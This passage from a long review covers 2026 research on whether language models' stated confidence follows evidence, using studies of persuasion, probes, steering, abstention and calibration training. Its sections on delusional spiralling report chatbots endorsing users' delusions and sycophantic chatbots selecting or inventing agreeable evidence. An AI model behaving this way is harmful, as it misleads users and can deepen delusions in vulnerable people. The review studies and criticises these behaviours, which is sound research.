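The four signals also ranked answers differently. Before persuasion, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56, while token-based confidence and P(True) both had 0.85. After persuasion, stated confidence rose to 0.73, token-based confidence fell to 0.63, and P(True) was nearly unchanged at 0.86. The fourth signal, a frozen probe's score, rose even on answers that stayed wrong, but on questions the probe had not seen in training, this result held in only two of six models.

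Qwen still got 81 questions wrong after being asked each one again. Starting a new conversation or letting it abstain corrected none of these errors, although it abstained on 94% of them. It also abstained on 62% of the questions it had answered correctly, so abstaining was only a rough sign of error. Giving it the right answer corrected 75% to 95% of the errors, depending on the wording.

Tran also tested real documents, adding one sentence retrieved from the sources for each question. In four models, a sentence that contained the right answer corrected 67% to 76% of the persistent errors, and one without it corrected 2% to 12%. On questions the models had answered correctly, adding a sentence without the answer lowered accuracy from 100% to between 30% and 78%. These models seem to respond to an answer in the context whether a user or a document supplies it, which supports Shapira and colleagues'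 view that deference to users is part of a broader tendency.

### Very long conversations with real users

These experiments last a few turns, but some people talk to a chatbot for weeks. Journalists and support groups have reported users who became convinced during such conversations that they had made a great discovery or that the chatbot was sentient. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) studied chat logs from 19 people who had experienced such delusions, totaling 390,447 messages. Where the researchers could identify the chatbot, most users had mainly used GPT-4o.

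A language model labelled each message according to whether it endorsed a delusion, meaning an impossible or highly implausible idea that the writer seemed to believe. It found such endorsements in 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots'. The researchers then estimated how much each endorsement changed the odds that later messages would also endorse a delusion. For a chatbot message, the model has this form:

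log-odds of endorsement = baseline + influence of the user's earlier messages + influence of the chatbot's earlier messages

Each endorsement adds to the influence on later messages, and that influence fades by a constant proportion with each message from the speaker it affects. The same kind of equation describes the users' messages, so there are four pathways in total. The table gives the estimates, with influence in natural log-odds. The half-life is the number of messages it takes for the influence to fall by half.

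| Pathway | Initial strength | Half-life | Average accumulated influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User to own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

The user's influence on the chatbot starts strongest but loses more than three quarters of its strength with each chatbot message. The influence of the chatbot's own earlier messages fades slowly enough to build up. If the chatbot endorsed a delusion in every message, that influence would reach about four times that of one message, compared with 1.3 times for the user's influence on the chatbot. On average, the chatbot's earlier messages roughly tripled the odds that its next message would endorse a delusion, partly because the chatbots endorsed delusions more often than the users did and so had more influence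 to accumulate.

The researchers also fitted a version in which the chatbot has no influence on the user, and it matched the data much less closely. This is evidence that the chatbot and the user reinforce each other, rather than the chatbot only echoing the user.

But a message that helps predict a later one need not have caused it. A conversation that stays on one delusional subject for an hour will contain many endorsements from both sides, even if neither influences the other. The labelling may also exaggerate the links, because the labelling model was given the three preceding messages along with each one it judged. An endorsement in those messages could have made it more likely to label the next message as one too. Human raters also judged that about a third of the user messages it marked as delusional were not.

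The sample came from a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them, and from contacts in the media. It can't show how common such conversations are or whether the same pathway would dominate in conversations that went well. The study had no comparison group of people who discussed similar ideas without becoming deluded.

The results fit the self-conditioning account, but they don't show how sure the chatbot was, because a message that calls an idea probable and one that calls it certain can both count as endorsements. Mehta and colleagues point out that the labels don't measure the users' conviction or the chatbots' internal states. To study confidence, researchers could stop the same logs at intervals and ask the model how probable the central claim is, with its own earlier messages either visible or removed.

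### Selective agreement can mislead a rational user

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) shows theoretically that even users who reason well can end up in a delusional spiral. A simulated user starts out 50% confident in a claim and voices an opinion in each round. The chatbot replies with a piece of evidence that has a Bayes factor of 1.5 for or against the claim. An impartial chatbot picks a true item at random, while a sycophantic one picks or invents an item that supports what the user has just said.

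The simulated user updates correctly but assumes that the chatbot is impartial. Twelve more items on one side than the other take the user past 99% confidence. Half of the simulated users became almost certain of the false claim within 100 rounds when the chatbot always flattered them, while almost none did when it was impartial. Chandra and colleagues report that two remedies reduced the problem without removing it. One limited the chatbot to true statements, though it could still choose which ones to present, and the other told the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic.

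In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) consider a chatbot that generates examples from the user's own hypothesis, and a user who treats them as examples from the world. They prove that each user grows more certain of the hypothesis they began with, though the average belief over many users doesn't change. These beliefs satisfy the martingale property, so a Martingale Score of zero doesn't guarantee that growing confidence reflects the evidence.

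Batista and Griffiths had 557 people play a version of Wason's number game in which the rule was "all even numbers". When GPT-5.1 supplied random examples that fitted the rule, 29.5% of participants discovered it. With the chatbot's default behaviour, only 5.9% did. They also report that the default chatbot raised people's confidence about as much as one instructed to be sycophantic.

The same problem arises when a user gives a language model only the documents that support their view. The model can weigh each document correctly and still become too confident if it doesn't account for how the user chose them.

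## Whether the model's internal signals follow evidence better than its words

According to the separate-report account, a model's internal activity can follow the evidence even when its stated confidence does not. Researchers test this with linear probes. As a language model processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a prediction. Researchers choose weights that work on labelled examples, without changing the language model, and then test the probe on new examples.

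### Grades of clinical evidence

Medical organizations grade claims by how well research supports them. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) compares the grades a probe reads from a model's activations with the grades the model states. It uses 20,611 claims, each with one of four grades from high to very low, and 22 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, including medical and reasoning models. The table gives median results on 3,093 test claims, leaving out models that gave no usable grades.

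| Measure | Probe | Stated grade, no examples | Stated grade, eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct grade | 47% | 22% | 22% |
| Rank correlation with the true grade | 0.34 | −0.03 | 0.08 |

The probe is far more accurate than the models' own answers, but this comparison favors the probe. It learned from thousands of examples how common each grade is, while the models saw at most eight examples, two for each grade. Always answering "low", the most common grade, would be right 49% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Rank correlation is a fairer comparison because it depends only on whether better-supported claims get higher grades. By that measure, the probe's grades follow the evidence somewhat, and the models' stated grades hardly follow it at all.

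Most of that information is in the wording of the claims. A classifier that only counts words and letter sequences, without using a language model, had an AUROC of 0.789, compared with a median of 0.718 for the probes. Combining the two did worse than counting alone. The probe also worked best on the smallest model, which would be odd if it were detecting an understanding of medical evidence. When Tayebi Arasteh trained the probe on two grading systems and tested it on a third, its AUROC fell to 0.52, about chance. But it clearly beat a classifier based on the claim's length, hedging words and rarity of vocabulary, so it did detect more than tone.

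About 96% of the graded claims come from a single database of clinical trials, and their grades depend on how rigorous each trial was compared with the others. The model sees a sentence about what the trial found, but not how the researchers ran it. Since the context contains no evidence for the claim, the study tests whether the claim sounds well supported rather than whether confidence follows the evidence.

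### Certainty when the evidence is in view

A smaller study, *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026), does put the evidence in the prompt. It gave Qwen3-4B short puzzles about a hidden object. For example, a pencil is in the red, white or blue box, and the model has to say whether it is in the blue one. The model should be certain if the story rules out both other boxes, and uncertain if it rules out only one of them.

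The researchers also looked for patterns of internal activity that were stronger in the uncertain puzzles and pushed the model toward words like "might". They boosted the top twenty in cases where the model had wrongly expressed certainty.

| How the model answers | Wrongly certain | Errors corrected by the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Completes a sentence ("is" or "might be") | 14% | 32 of 34 |
| May answer "I don't know" | 27% | 30 of 82 |
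| Gives a score from 1 to 5 | 80% | 1 of 241 |

The evidence was the same in all three formats, yet the model was wrongly certain almost six times as often when it answered with a number as when it answered in words. Wording alone may not fix this, because boosting the patterns that control "might" has some effect on "I don't know" but hardly any on the score. The score barely changes because the model already gave "5" a probability of about 95% in these cases. When the researchers suppressed the same patterns in puzzles where the model had correctly said "might", it stopped saying "might" altogether.

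This is better evidence for the separate-report account than the clinical grades are, and it resembles the coin tasks, where some small models' predictions followed a record that their stated estimates did not reflect. But Qwen3-4B is a small model, and it answered without reasoning. The request for a score was also ambiguous, because it referred to the model's confidence in "the answer" before the model had given one. Mazzaccara and colleagues boosted the patterns only in replies they knew to be wrong, so their results don't show how many correct, certain replies the boost would harm.

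### Where the stated figure comes from

A model could work out its confidence when asked, or retrieve a judgement it made earlier. Kumaran and colleagues used trivia questions to test which it does, mainly with Gemma 3 27B. Their prompt contained a question and the model's answer, followed by a line break, instructions with a list of ten confidence grades, and finally "Confidence:". The model processes text from left to right, so its activity at the line break can't depend on the instructions that follow.

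The first experiment used steering, which changes a model's activations directly. It added the average difference in activations between high-confidence and low-confidence answers at a single token position. Steering at the line break raised or lowered the stated confidence, most strongly in layers 21 to 25 of the model's 62, but steering one token later had no effect. Steering at the final colon worked best in layers 30 to 35.

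Next they hid the answer by replacing its activations with averages from other questions, which lowered the stated confidence to the lowest grade. They then restored the original activations only at the line break, a method called patching. Restoring them there in one layer brought back 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring them at the following token brought back none.

The activity at the line break might represent the answer itself rather than confidence in it. To check, the researchers transplanted this activity from one question to another. Activity from a low-confidence question lowered the model's stated confidence on a high-confidence question, but activity from another high-confidence question did not, even though its answer was different.

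The final experiment blocked attention between chosen tokens. In a shortened prompt, blocking the final colon's access to the question and answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than blocking an irrelevant token did. Blocking its access to the line break changed about 21%. In the full prompt this made no difference, probably because the signal also travels through the hundred or more tokens in between.

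These experiments are good evidence that the model evaluates its answer before anyone asks for a number. The number also reflects more than how predictable the answer's words were. Six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and the activity at the line break explained a further 38%. One possible weakness is that the prompt opens by telling the model it will see an answer it gave before, which could hint that a judgement will follow.

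Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones slightly less well than the average token probability did (AUROC 0.71 versus 0.75), so a separate evaluation isn't necessarily more accurate. In reasoning models, the information behind stated confidence is also less confined to one place. Averaging out the activity at the line break in Magistral Small had no effect on confidence, apparently because the written reasoning held much of the same information.

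### Evidence that arrives after the answer

If the model retrieves a judgement it made when it answered, its stated confidence may not reflect a document added after the answer. This is an inference, because Kumaran and colleagues never put new evidence between the answer and the request for confidence.

Suppose a model reads the maintenance log and the witness statement and concludes with 89% confidence that the valve leaked. The user then adds the normal pressure reading and asks how sure the model is of its answer. It should now report 73%, but a model that only retrieved its stored judgement would still report 89%.

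Models are unlikely to rely purely on retrieving a stored judgement in practice. In the experiments on cities' latitudes, a smaller Gemma model's token-based confidence moved a long way, often too far, when advice arrived after its first answer. In EDB-Bio, models also revised their probabilities as new results came in, but they made a fresh estimate each time, so they could form a new judgement. A more plausible risk is that the stored judgement still has some influence when the model doesn't answer the question again. That would look like entrenchment, although the model would be reusing a judgement rather than treating its own words as evidence.

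One could test this by placing the pressure reading before the answer in half the cases and after it in the rest. The answer would have to be the same in both orders, and the confidence should be too. Blocking the final token's access to the late document would then show whether the model had used that document. The order matters only for late evidence, because a model that has read the whole file before answering can use all of it to form its judgement.

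### Whether confidence guides decisions

If a model's confidence is more than wording, it should affect what the model does. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tests this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o first had to answer every question, then saw them all again with an option to abstain, which it chose 57% of the time. It was about equally likely to answer or abstain on questions where its token-based confidence in the first round, rescaled for calibration, had been 77%.

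Stated confidence also predicted abstention in all four models tested, even after the researchers accounted for token-based confidence, although token-based confidence better predicted which answers were right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran similarly found that stated confidence was better at predicting whether a model would give or withhold its answer than whether the answer was right.

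To test whether confidence causes abstention, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B as they had in the experiments on stated confidence. Abstention ranged from 66.5% with steering toward low confidence to 7.0% with steering toward high confidence, compared with 28% without steering. However, they built the steering pattern by comparing cases where the model strongly preferred its best answer to abstaining with cases where it preferred it only slightly. Adding the pattern may therefore have pushed the model toward or away from the "abstain" option directly, rather than by changing its confidence.

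Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, reach the opposite conclusion. Their models gained a point for a right answer, lost λ points for a wrong one and got nothing for abstaining. With a probability p of being right, answering is worthwhile only if

p − (1 − p) × λ ≥ 0, which means p ≥ λ/(1 + λ).

A penalty of 10 points requires 91% confidence to answer, and a penalty of 100 requires 99%. But the models almost never abstained, even at the highest penalties, and telling them to base the decision on their confidence made almost no difference. The table shows results for penalties of 10 or more on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. The last two columns give the average score, scaled for the size of the penalty, with one using the model's own decisions and the other applying the formula to its stated confidence.

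| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that fit the formula | Score, own decisions | Score, formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.69 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 76% | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3-Next, reasoning | 94% | 49% | −0.79 | −0.37 |

Wang and colleagues take the improvement as a sign that the models have useful confidence figures but don't use them. However, a model that abstained every time would score 0, and none of the ten models beat that with either method. Much of the improvement may come from abstaining more often. The remaining losses come from overconfidence, so the figures are also inaccurate. The researchers also acknowledge that a model's decisions may match an internal confidence it doesn't state.

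The instructions probably explain much of the disagreement between the two studies. The models that frequently abstained had instructions saying that some questions might have no right answer and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". In a further test, these models were given a confidence threshold directly instead of having to derive one from a penalty. GPT-4o then abstained more as the threshold rose, but it was too cautious. When its confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of only 46%. Gemma's abstention hardly changed with the threshold until the researchers tried twenty rewordings and picked the one that produced the most abstention at the highest threshold.

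So confidence seems to influence which questions a model skips once it is willing to skip any. Models are much worse at judging how readily they should skip. A model's decision to answer is therefore weak evidence that it is highly confident, even after a warning that mistakes have serious consequences.

### Directions inside the model

A probe's weights define a direction in the model's activation space, and the probe measures how far the model's activations lie along it. Miao and Ungar argue that stated confidence is poorly calibrated because accuracy and stated confidence have separate directions, almost at right angles. If so, activations could move far along the accuracy direction without changing the stated number.

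A right angle between two directions is weak evidence that they carry separate information, because in a space with thousands of dimensions even two randomly chosen directions are usually close to perpendicular. Perpendicular directions can also share information. In Tayebi Arasteh's clinical data, the directions for evidence grade and factual truth were 89 degrees apart, yet the grade direction predicted truth with an AUROC of 0.84 because grade and truth were correlated in that collection of claims. When he balanced the claims to remove the correlation, the AUROC fell to 0.50, which is chance level. Steering and patching experiments, which change the model's internal activity and observe its stated confidence, are therefore more informative than the angle between two directions.

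Long conversations can also make internal signals harder to interpret. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that the internal representation of a fact can shift as the conversation goes on. If a probe reads 90% at the start and 40% after fifty turns, the model's assessment of the fact may have changed, or the probe's direction may no longer measure the same thing. To tell these apart, a researcher would need to check the probe at each stage on facts the conversation hasn't touched and on facts that clear new evidence has confirmed or refuted.

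If the assessment itself has changed, the internal signal can drift for the same reasons as the stated confidence, so it is not a fixed record of what the model learned in training that one can check its words against. In Tran's persuasion experiments, for example, the probe's score rose in some models even on answers that stayed wrong.

### How the request changes the number

Researchers need to know how much of the gap between a model's words and its internal signals comes from the way they asked before they conclude that the words lag behind. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, varied the prompts for open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For their main confidence results, they gave five models the same questions in five formats, then asked each model in a follow-up message how confident it was.

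On a hard exam with ten options per question, the five small models' average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above their token-based confidence. Asking for a percentage instead of a decimal didn't remove the gap, and changed it by less than 10 points in four of the five models, so the overconfidence didn't depend on one phrasing. On easier tests, stated confidence was often at least as well calibrated as token-based confidence.

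How often a model gave a usable number was much less stable. With one rewording of the task, Mistral 7B stated a readable confidence in fewer than 5% of its replies on three of the five tests. With three other wordings, the rate ranged from 29% to 100%. An average over only the readable replies would not show this variation, and the excluded replies may not be typical.

Token-based confidence also depends on whether the researcher uses the raw probability of the chosen letter or divides it by the total probability of all the valid letters. This choice changed the calibration error by 0.149 on average. In one case with Mistral, it cut the error from 0.891 to 0.066 without any change in the model or its answers. So a study that finds stated confidence worse than an internal signal should show that the result holds under reasonable changes to how each is measured. These figures come from small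 models, and larger ones may give usable numbers more reliably.

### What a better internal signal would prove

Suppose a probe reads 89% when the valve file contains a strong maintenance log and 67% when it contains a weak one, while the model states 90% both times. This would strongly support the separate-report account, because the model's internal signals would reflect the difference in evidence but its stated confidence would not. Users could also benefit, since whoever runs the model could show them the probe's figure.

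It wouldn't follow that the model was really 89% confident. The probe is trained on the researcher's labels, so it can detect information that the model never uses, just as the clinical probe detected the vocabulary of trial reports. To show that the model uses the signal, an experimenter would have to change the activity and check whether the model's conclusion about the leak also changes.

The probe would also have to meet the same four requirements as stated confidence. A file with strong evidence for a leak may mention the valve more often, so a probe that counts mentions would appear to follow the evidence. An email repeating the maintenance log would raise that probe's reading without adding evidence, so the experimenter should test the probe with such an email, as well as with irrelevant pages and a shuffled order.

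A probe's failure would be more revealing if its reading rose each time the model restated its conclusion. The problem would then be how the model weighs its own words, as the self-conditioning account predicts, and asking for the confidence number differently would be unlikely to help. Among these studies, the puzzles about boxes come closest to testing this, but their evidence is only a few sentences long.

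## Whether training or procedure can restore the link

The three accounts suggest different fixes. If stated confidence is a separate report, the model's internal activity may already contain better information, and training could teach the model to state a number that reflects it. If the model's own words raise its confidence, it has to learn to discount them, or someone has to keep them out of its context. If the evidence account is right, the model mostly adjusts its confidence in the right direction and only needs to learn how much to adjust it.

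### Rewarding honest confidence

Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the rewarded attempts become more likely. The reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, so this reward does not train the model to report doubt.

A proper scoring rule gives it one. Suppose a model believes that its answer has a 70% chance of being right, and states a confidence of q. Its expected Brier score, which here is a penalty, is:

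0.7 × (1 − q)² + 0.3 × q² = 0.21 + (q − 0.7)²

If a model is right 70% of the time, its expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.21 when its stated confidence is 70%, 0.25 at 90% and 0.30 at 100%. The score is also 0.25 at 50%, so being underconfident by 20 points is penalized as much as being overconfident by 20 points.

This penalty can't be the whole reward, because a model can avoid it by giving a plainly wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. When Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the Brier penalty alone in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, it gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero. They instead subtract the penalty from the usual reward for a right answer. A model that accurately states its chance p of being right then earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average. An answer with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.49 on average and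 one with a 40% chance earns 0.16, so the model does best by giving its most probable answer and stating that probability accurately.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. Each prompt had eight paragraphs, and in two thirds of the cases they left out one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer. The table compares the results with those of ordinary training, both on similar questions and on six other question sets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

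| Measure | Ordinary reward | With Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, similar questions | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| ECE, similar questions | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| AUROC, similar questions | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy, other sets | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| ECE, other sets | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| AUROC, other sets | 0.50 | 0.68 |

Much of the gain on similar questions comes from lower stated confidence. The Brier score on these questions improved from 0.37 to 0.21, but a model that was right 62% of the time and always gave 62% confidence would score about 0.24. The AUROC shows that the trained model also learned to distinguish its better answers from its worse ones. On the other sets, its calibration error was still high, and its confidence in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100%. The method also helped less with the newer Qwen3 8B, where the error on similar questions fell only from 0.36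 to 0.23.

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule. The reward is log(p) if the answer is right and log(1 − p) if it is wrong, where p is the stated confidence. Before rescaling, the reward for a wrong answer is −1.2 at 70% confidence and −4.6 at 99%. The model writes its answer first, and training changes only how it states its confidence in that answer, so the reward doesn't encourage deliberately bad answers.

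With Llama 3 8B, the calibration error on trivia fell from 0.346 to 0.023 and the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63%. On medical exam questions, which the model had not been trained on, the error fell from 0.448 to 0.115. On common-sense questions the error rose slightly, from 0.282 to 0.293, but the AUROC improved from 0.54 to 0.64.

Since accuracy didn't change, the improvement must be in how the model reports its confidence. This supports the separate-report account, at least for short questions. But training also showed the model thousands of examples of what it gets right and wrong, so part of the improvement may come from learning which kinds of question are hard for it. A probe of the model's internal activity, trained on the same trivia, was about as well calibrated on trivia questions. Its error on the medical questions was 0.210, so the trained model's stated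 confidence generalized better to new material than the probe did.

In *LoVEC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to long answers. Their models add a confidence score from 0 to 10 after every sentence, and the reward depends on how well the score agrees with a fact-checker's verdict on that sentence. They trained Llama 3 8B on questions about one collection of people and things, then tested it on two others. On a fixed set of biographies, the calibration error fell from 0.24 to 0.04. The rank correlation between confidence and factual accuracy rose from 0.01 to 0.65, about the same as the 0.64 from a method that samples several answers and compares them. The trained model was about twenty times faster than that method because it needs only one answer.

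### No test of growing evidence

None of these three experiments gave a model more evidence on the same question and asked it again. Damani and colleagues varied how many useful paragraphs a prompt contained, but their main results don't show whether confidence fell when paragraphs were missing. Bani-Harouni and colleagues used a trivia collection that comes with supporting documents but left the documents out. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the context grew, but only with more sentences of the answer and their scores.

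A model can earn a better reward by learning which questions are hard, without reading the documents more closely. It can also keep counting copied evidence twice if its training material rarely contains copies. In principle, a proper scoring rule works just as well as the file grows, because the model scores best at each stage by stating the probability given everything it has read so far. The closest test is Ibis0, which Igoe and colleagues trained on biological results with a Brier reward. One version updated its probabilities by close to the right amount.

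### Teaching the right update

A model trained on outcomes needs many cases to learn the right confidence, because individual outcomes are noisy. If the valve file justifies 73% confidence in a leak, the valve will still turn out to be sound in 27% of such cases. Bayesian teaching instead trains the model on the probabilities an ideal updater would give. For the valve file, the model would learn to state 80% after the maintenance log, 89% after the witness and 73% after the pressure reading. Qiu and colleagues reported in *Nature Communications* in 2026 that this kind of teaching improves probabilistic reasoning in language models. However, someone has to know the probabilities, which limits the method to constructed cases or cases with a good statistical model.

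Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, start from targets of this kind and add lessons about copied evidence. In one example, the probability that a valve is open starts at 65%. Ava, who has been right in 8 of 10 earlier measurements, checks the valve and reports that it is open. Cleo then reads Ava's report and also writes "open" without checking the valve. Ava's report has a Bayes factor of 3, which raises the probability to 85%, and Cleo's report should leave it there. A reader who mistook Cleo's report for a second check of the same quality would raise the probability to 94%.

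The training compares versions of the same file and penalizes a model in three cases:

- when its probability changes after a report that only repeats earlier evidence
- when a new observation moves it by the wrong amount because of other reports already in the file
- when the order of two new observations changes the result

The group trained two small models, Qwen3 4B and Phi-4-mini, with and without these penalties. They then added eight reports to a file one at a time, each repeating the original observation and quoting the model's own latest probability. The table gives the average drift and the typical error in updates on new evidence, converted to decibans.

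| Model and training | Drift after eight copies | Error on new evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, Bayesian targets only | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3 4B, with penalties | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| Phi-4-mini, Bayesian targets only | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| Phi-4-mini, with penalties | 0.5 | 1.8 |

A drift of 4.4 decibans is as large as a move from 50% to 73%. Since the copies quoted the model's own figures, the result suggests that training can also reduce self-conditioning, at least when the file includes the source of each report. The models still used new evidence, since their error after a single new observation was about the same with and without the penalties.

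The comparison is biased towards the new method, because the models trained on Bayesian targets alone never saw a copied report in training. Training them on ordinary targets for files with copies might have removed much of its advantage. The method also has drawbacks. When the starting probabilities and track records lay outside the range used in training, models trained with the penalties gave probabilities slightly further from Bayes' rule than models trained without them. In one Qwen run, the penalty for order effects slightly reduced them but increased the drift after copies.

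Huang and colleagues measured token-based confidence, the model's preference for "YES" over "NO" as its next word, so we don't know whether the confidence it would write as a number also improves. Every file also explicitly identified which reports were copies. In a real case file, the reader often has to work out that a letter and a set of minutes are based on the same inspection. A model that mistakes independent reports for copies will discard real evidence.

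### Training on repeated samples

Sampling a model several times takes a lot of compute, so one could try to train it to state, in a single answer, the confidence that repeated sampling would give. Cacioli (2026) tested this on Gemma 3 4B in a preregistered study, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*. The model answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each, and the number of right answers set the target confidence for each question, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Unlike agreement among samples, this target requires an answer key, and ten identical wrong answers would get a target of 5%.

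The plan failed. To avoid teaching the model wrong answers, training used only the 1,107 questions where the most common answer was right. Nearly all of these had a confidence target of 95%, so the model saw almost no examples of low confidence. Its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and its accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%, which met the plan's criteria for stopping.

Cacioli then tried again with all 2,000 questions, which he reports as exploratory. The AUROC rose to 0.774, and a control model trained on shuffled targets showed no such gain. But the model almost always stated 5% or 95%. Its answers were right 22% of the time when it stated 5% and 77% of the time when it stated 95%, so both numbers were too extreme. Accuracy was again about 7.5 points lower than before training. The result comes from one small model and one training run, but the reason for the first failure applies more widely.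 A model needs weak files in its training material to learn to lower its confidence when a file is weak.

### Procedures that need no training

Most users can't retrain a model, but they can change the context they give it and the questions they ask. Each of the following procedures addresses a different error and has its own drawback.

| Procedure | Extra work | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a fresh copy that sees only the documents | One more reading of the file | Useful calculations from the conversation |
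| Remove earlier verdicts | Finding and cutting every verdict | Agreement between related answers |
| List each item with its source first | A long list for a long file | Details that didn't fit the list |
| Shuffle the documents and average | One reading for each order | Chronology, if the documents lack dates |
| Ask what would change the conclusion | A short extra analysis | Justified confidence, if the model invents doubts |

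The best evidence for using a fresh copy comes from the experiment on cities' latitudes, where Gemma's confidence was far too high when it could see its earlier answer and about right when it couldn't. But with its answer hidden, Gemma also yielded too easily to an adviser who disagreed, so one critical memo in a file could sway a fresh copy too much. A fresh copy also has the same gaps in its knowledge as the first model. In Tran's experiment, starting a new conversation corrected none of the errors that Qwen had repeated when asked again. And if the first model collected the documents, the copy can judge only what that model found.

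A milder version of the same remedy removes the verdicts but keeps the rest of the conversation, and it can make calibration worse. Zhang and colleagues hid the scores of earlier sentences from their trained Llama model while it scored the next one. The calibration error rose from 0.025 to 0.044, and the rank correlation with accuracy fell from 0.57 to 0.43. They suggest that the earlier scores help the model concentrate on the current sentence. The model had also been trained with those scores visible, so the unfamiliar format may explain the worse results. The hidden scores were for other sentences, whereas the earlier verdicts in a long investigation are about the same conclusion. It therefore makes sense to hide a model's previous answer to the same question, but not necessarily every score it has written.

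Listing the evidence by source should help with double counting, because the email and the maintenance log it quotes would appear under one heading. In the coin experiments, writing out the counts before answering restored the right belief weight. However, the prompts used by Huang and colleagues already named the source of every report, and the models without the extra penalties still treated copies almost exactly like new observations. Those were small models that answered without reasoning, so a larger model might make better use of such a list. The list should also show how much evidence supports each entry, because a summary can leave out how firmly the model should hold a conclusion.

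Shuffling the evidence and averaging the answers has the clearest mathematical basis. In the earlier example of the belief-adjustment model, the two orders gave 32% and 68%, and their average is the 50% that Bayes' rule requires. A few dozen random orders are usually enough for a good approximation, despite the impossibility theorems about perfect invariance. But averaging removes only errors that differ from one reading to the next. When Damani and colleagues had their trained model analyse the same answer several times and averaged the stated confidences, the Brier score improved only modestly, because the confidences had hardly varied. If a model counts the email as a second log entry in every order, the average will contain the same error. Trying two or three orders first, and continuing only if the answers differ, takes less computation.

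There is only weak evidence that asking a model for its doubts corrects its stated confidence. Damani and colleagues asked their ordinarily trained model to analyse where its answer could be wrong before it stated its confidence. This took about 130 extra tokens and reduced the calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34 on similar questions, and from 0.46 to 0.39 on the other sets. The model trained with the Brier penalty had an error of 0.09 even when told to skip the analysis. Asking for doubts may be more useful during a search than after it. In Xiao and Yu's experiment, telling models to look for evidence against the leading hypothesis helped most where they had failed to find that evidence.

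A stricter version uses the martingale property. Before the model opens a lab report, the user asks what its confidence would be after a positive result and after a negative one. If both figures are higher than its present confidence, the user can tell before the result arrives that the model is inconsistent. A related question, called P(Sufficient), is whether the clues are enough to rule out every other answer. It worked well in the guessing games, but it doesn't give the probability that the answer is right.

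### What developers could measure

All the training experiments here used open models with roughly 3 to 9 billion parameters. Users of the leading commercial models can't repeat these experiments on them, because they can't retrain the models and often can't read their token probabilities. These users depend on what developers measure and publish, for instance in system cards, the reports that accompany new models.

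These users would learlittle from a calibration figure for short questions. Damani and colleagues' ordinarily trained model, for example, looked well calibrated on a common-sense test only because its uniformly high confidence happened to match its accuracy of about 90%. A more useful entry would give the Brier score and AUROC at several file lengths, and show how much stated confidence changes when the developer replaces strong evidence with weak evidence, repeats a document or hides the model's earlier answer.
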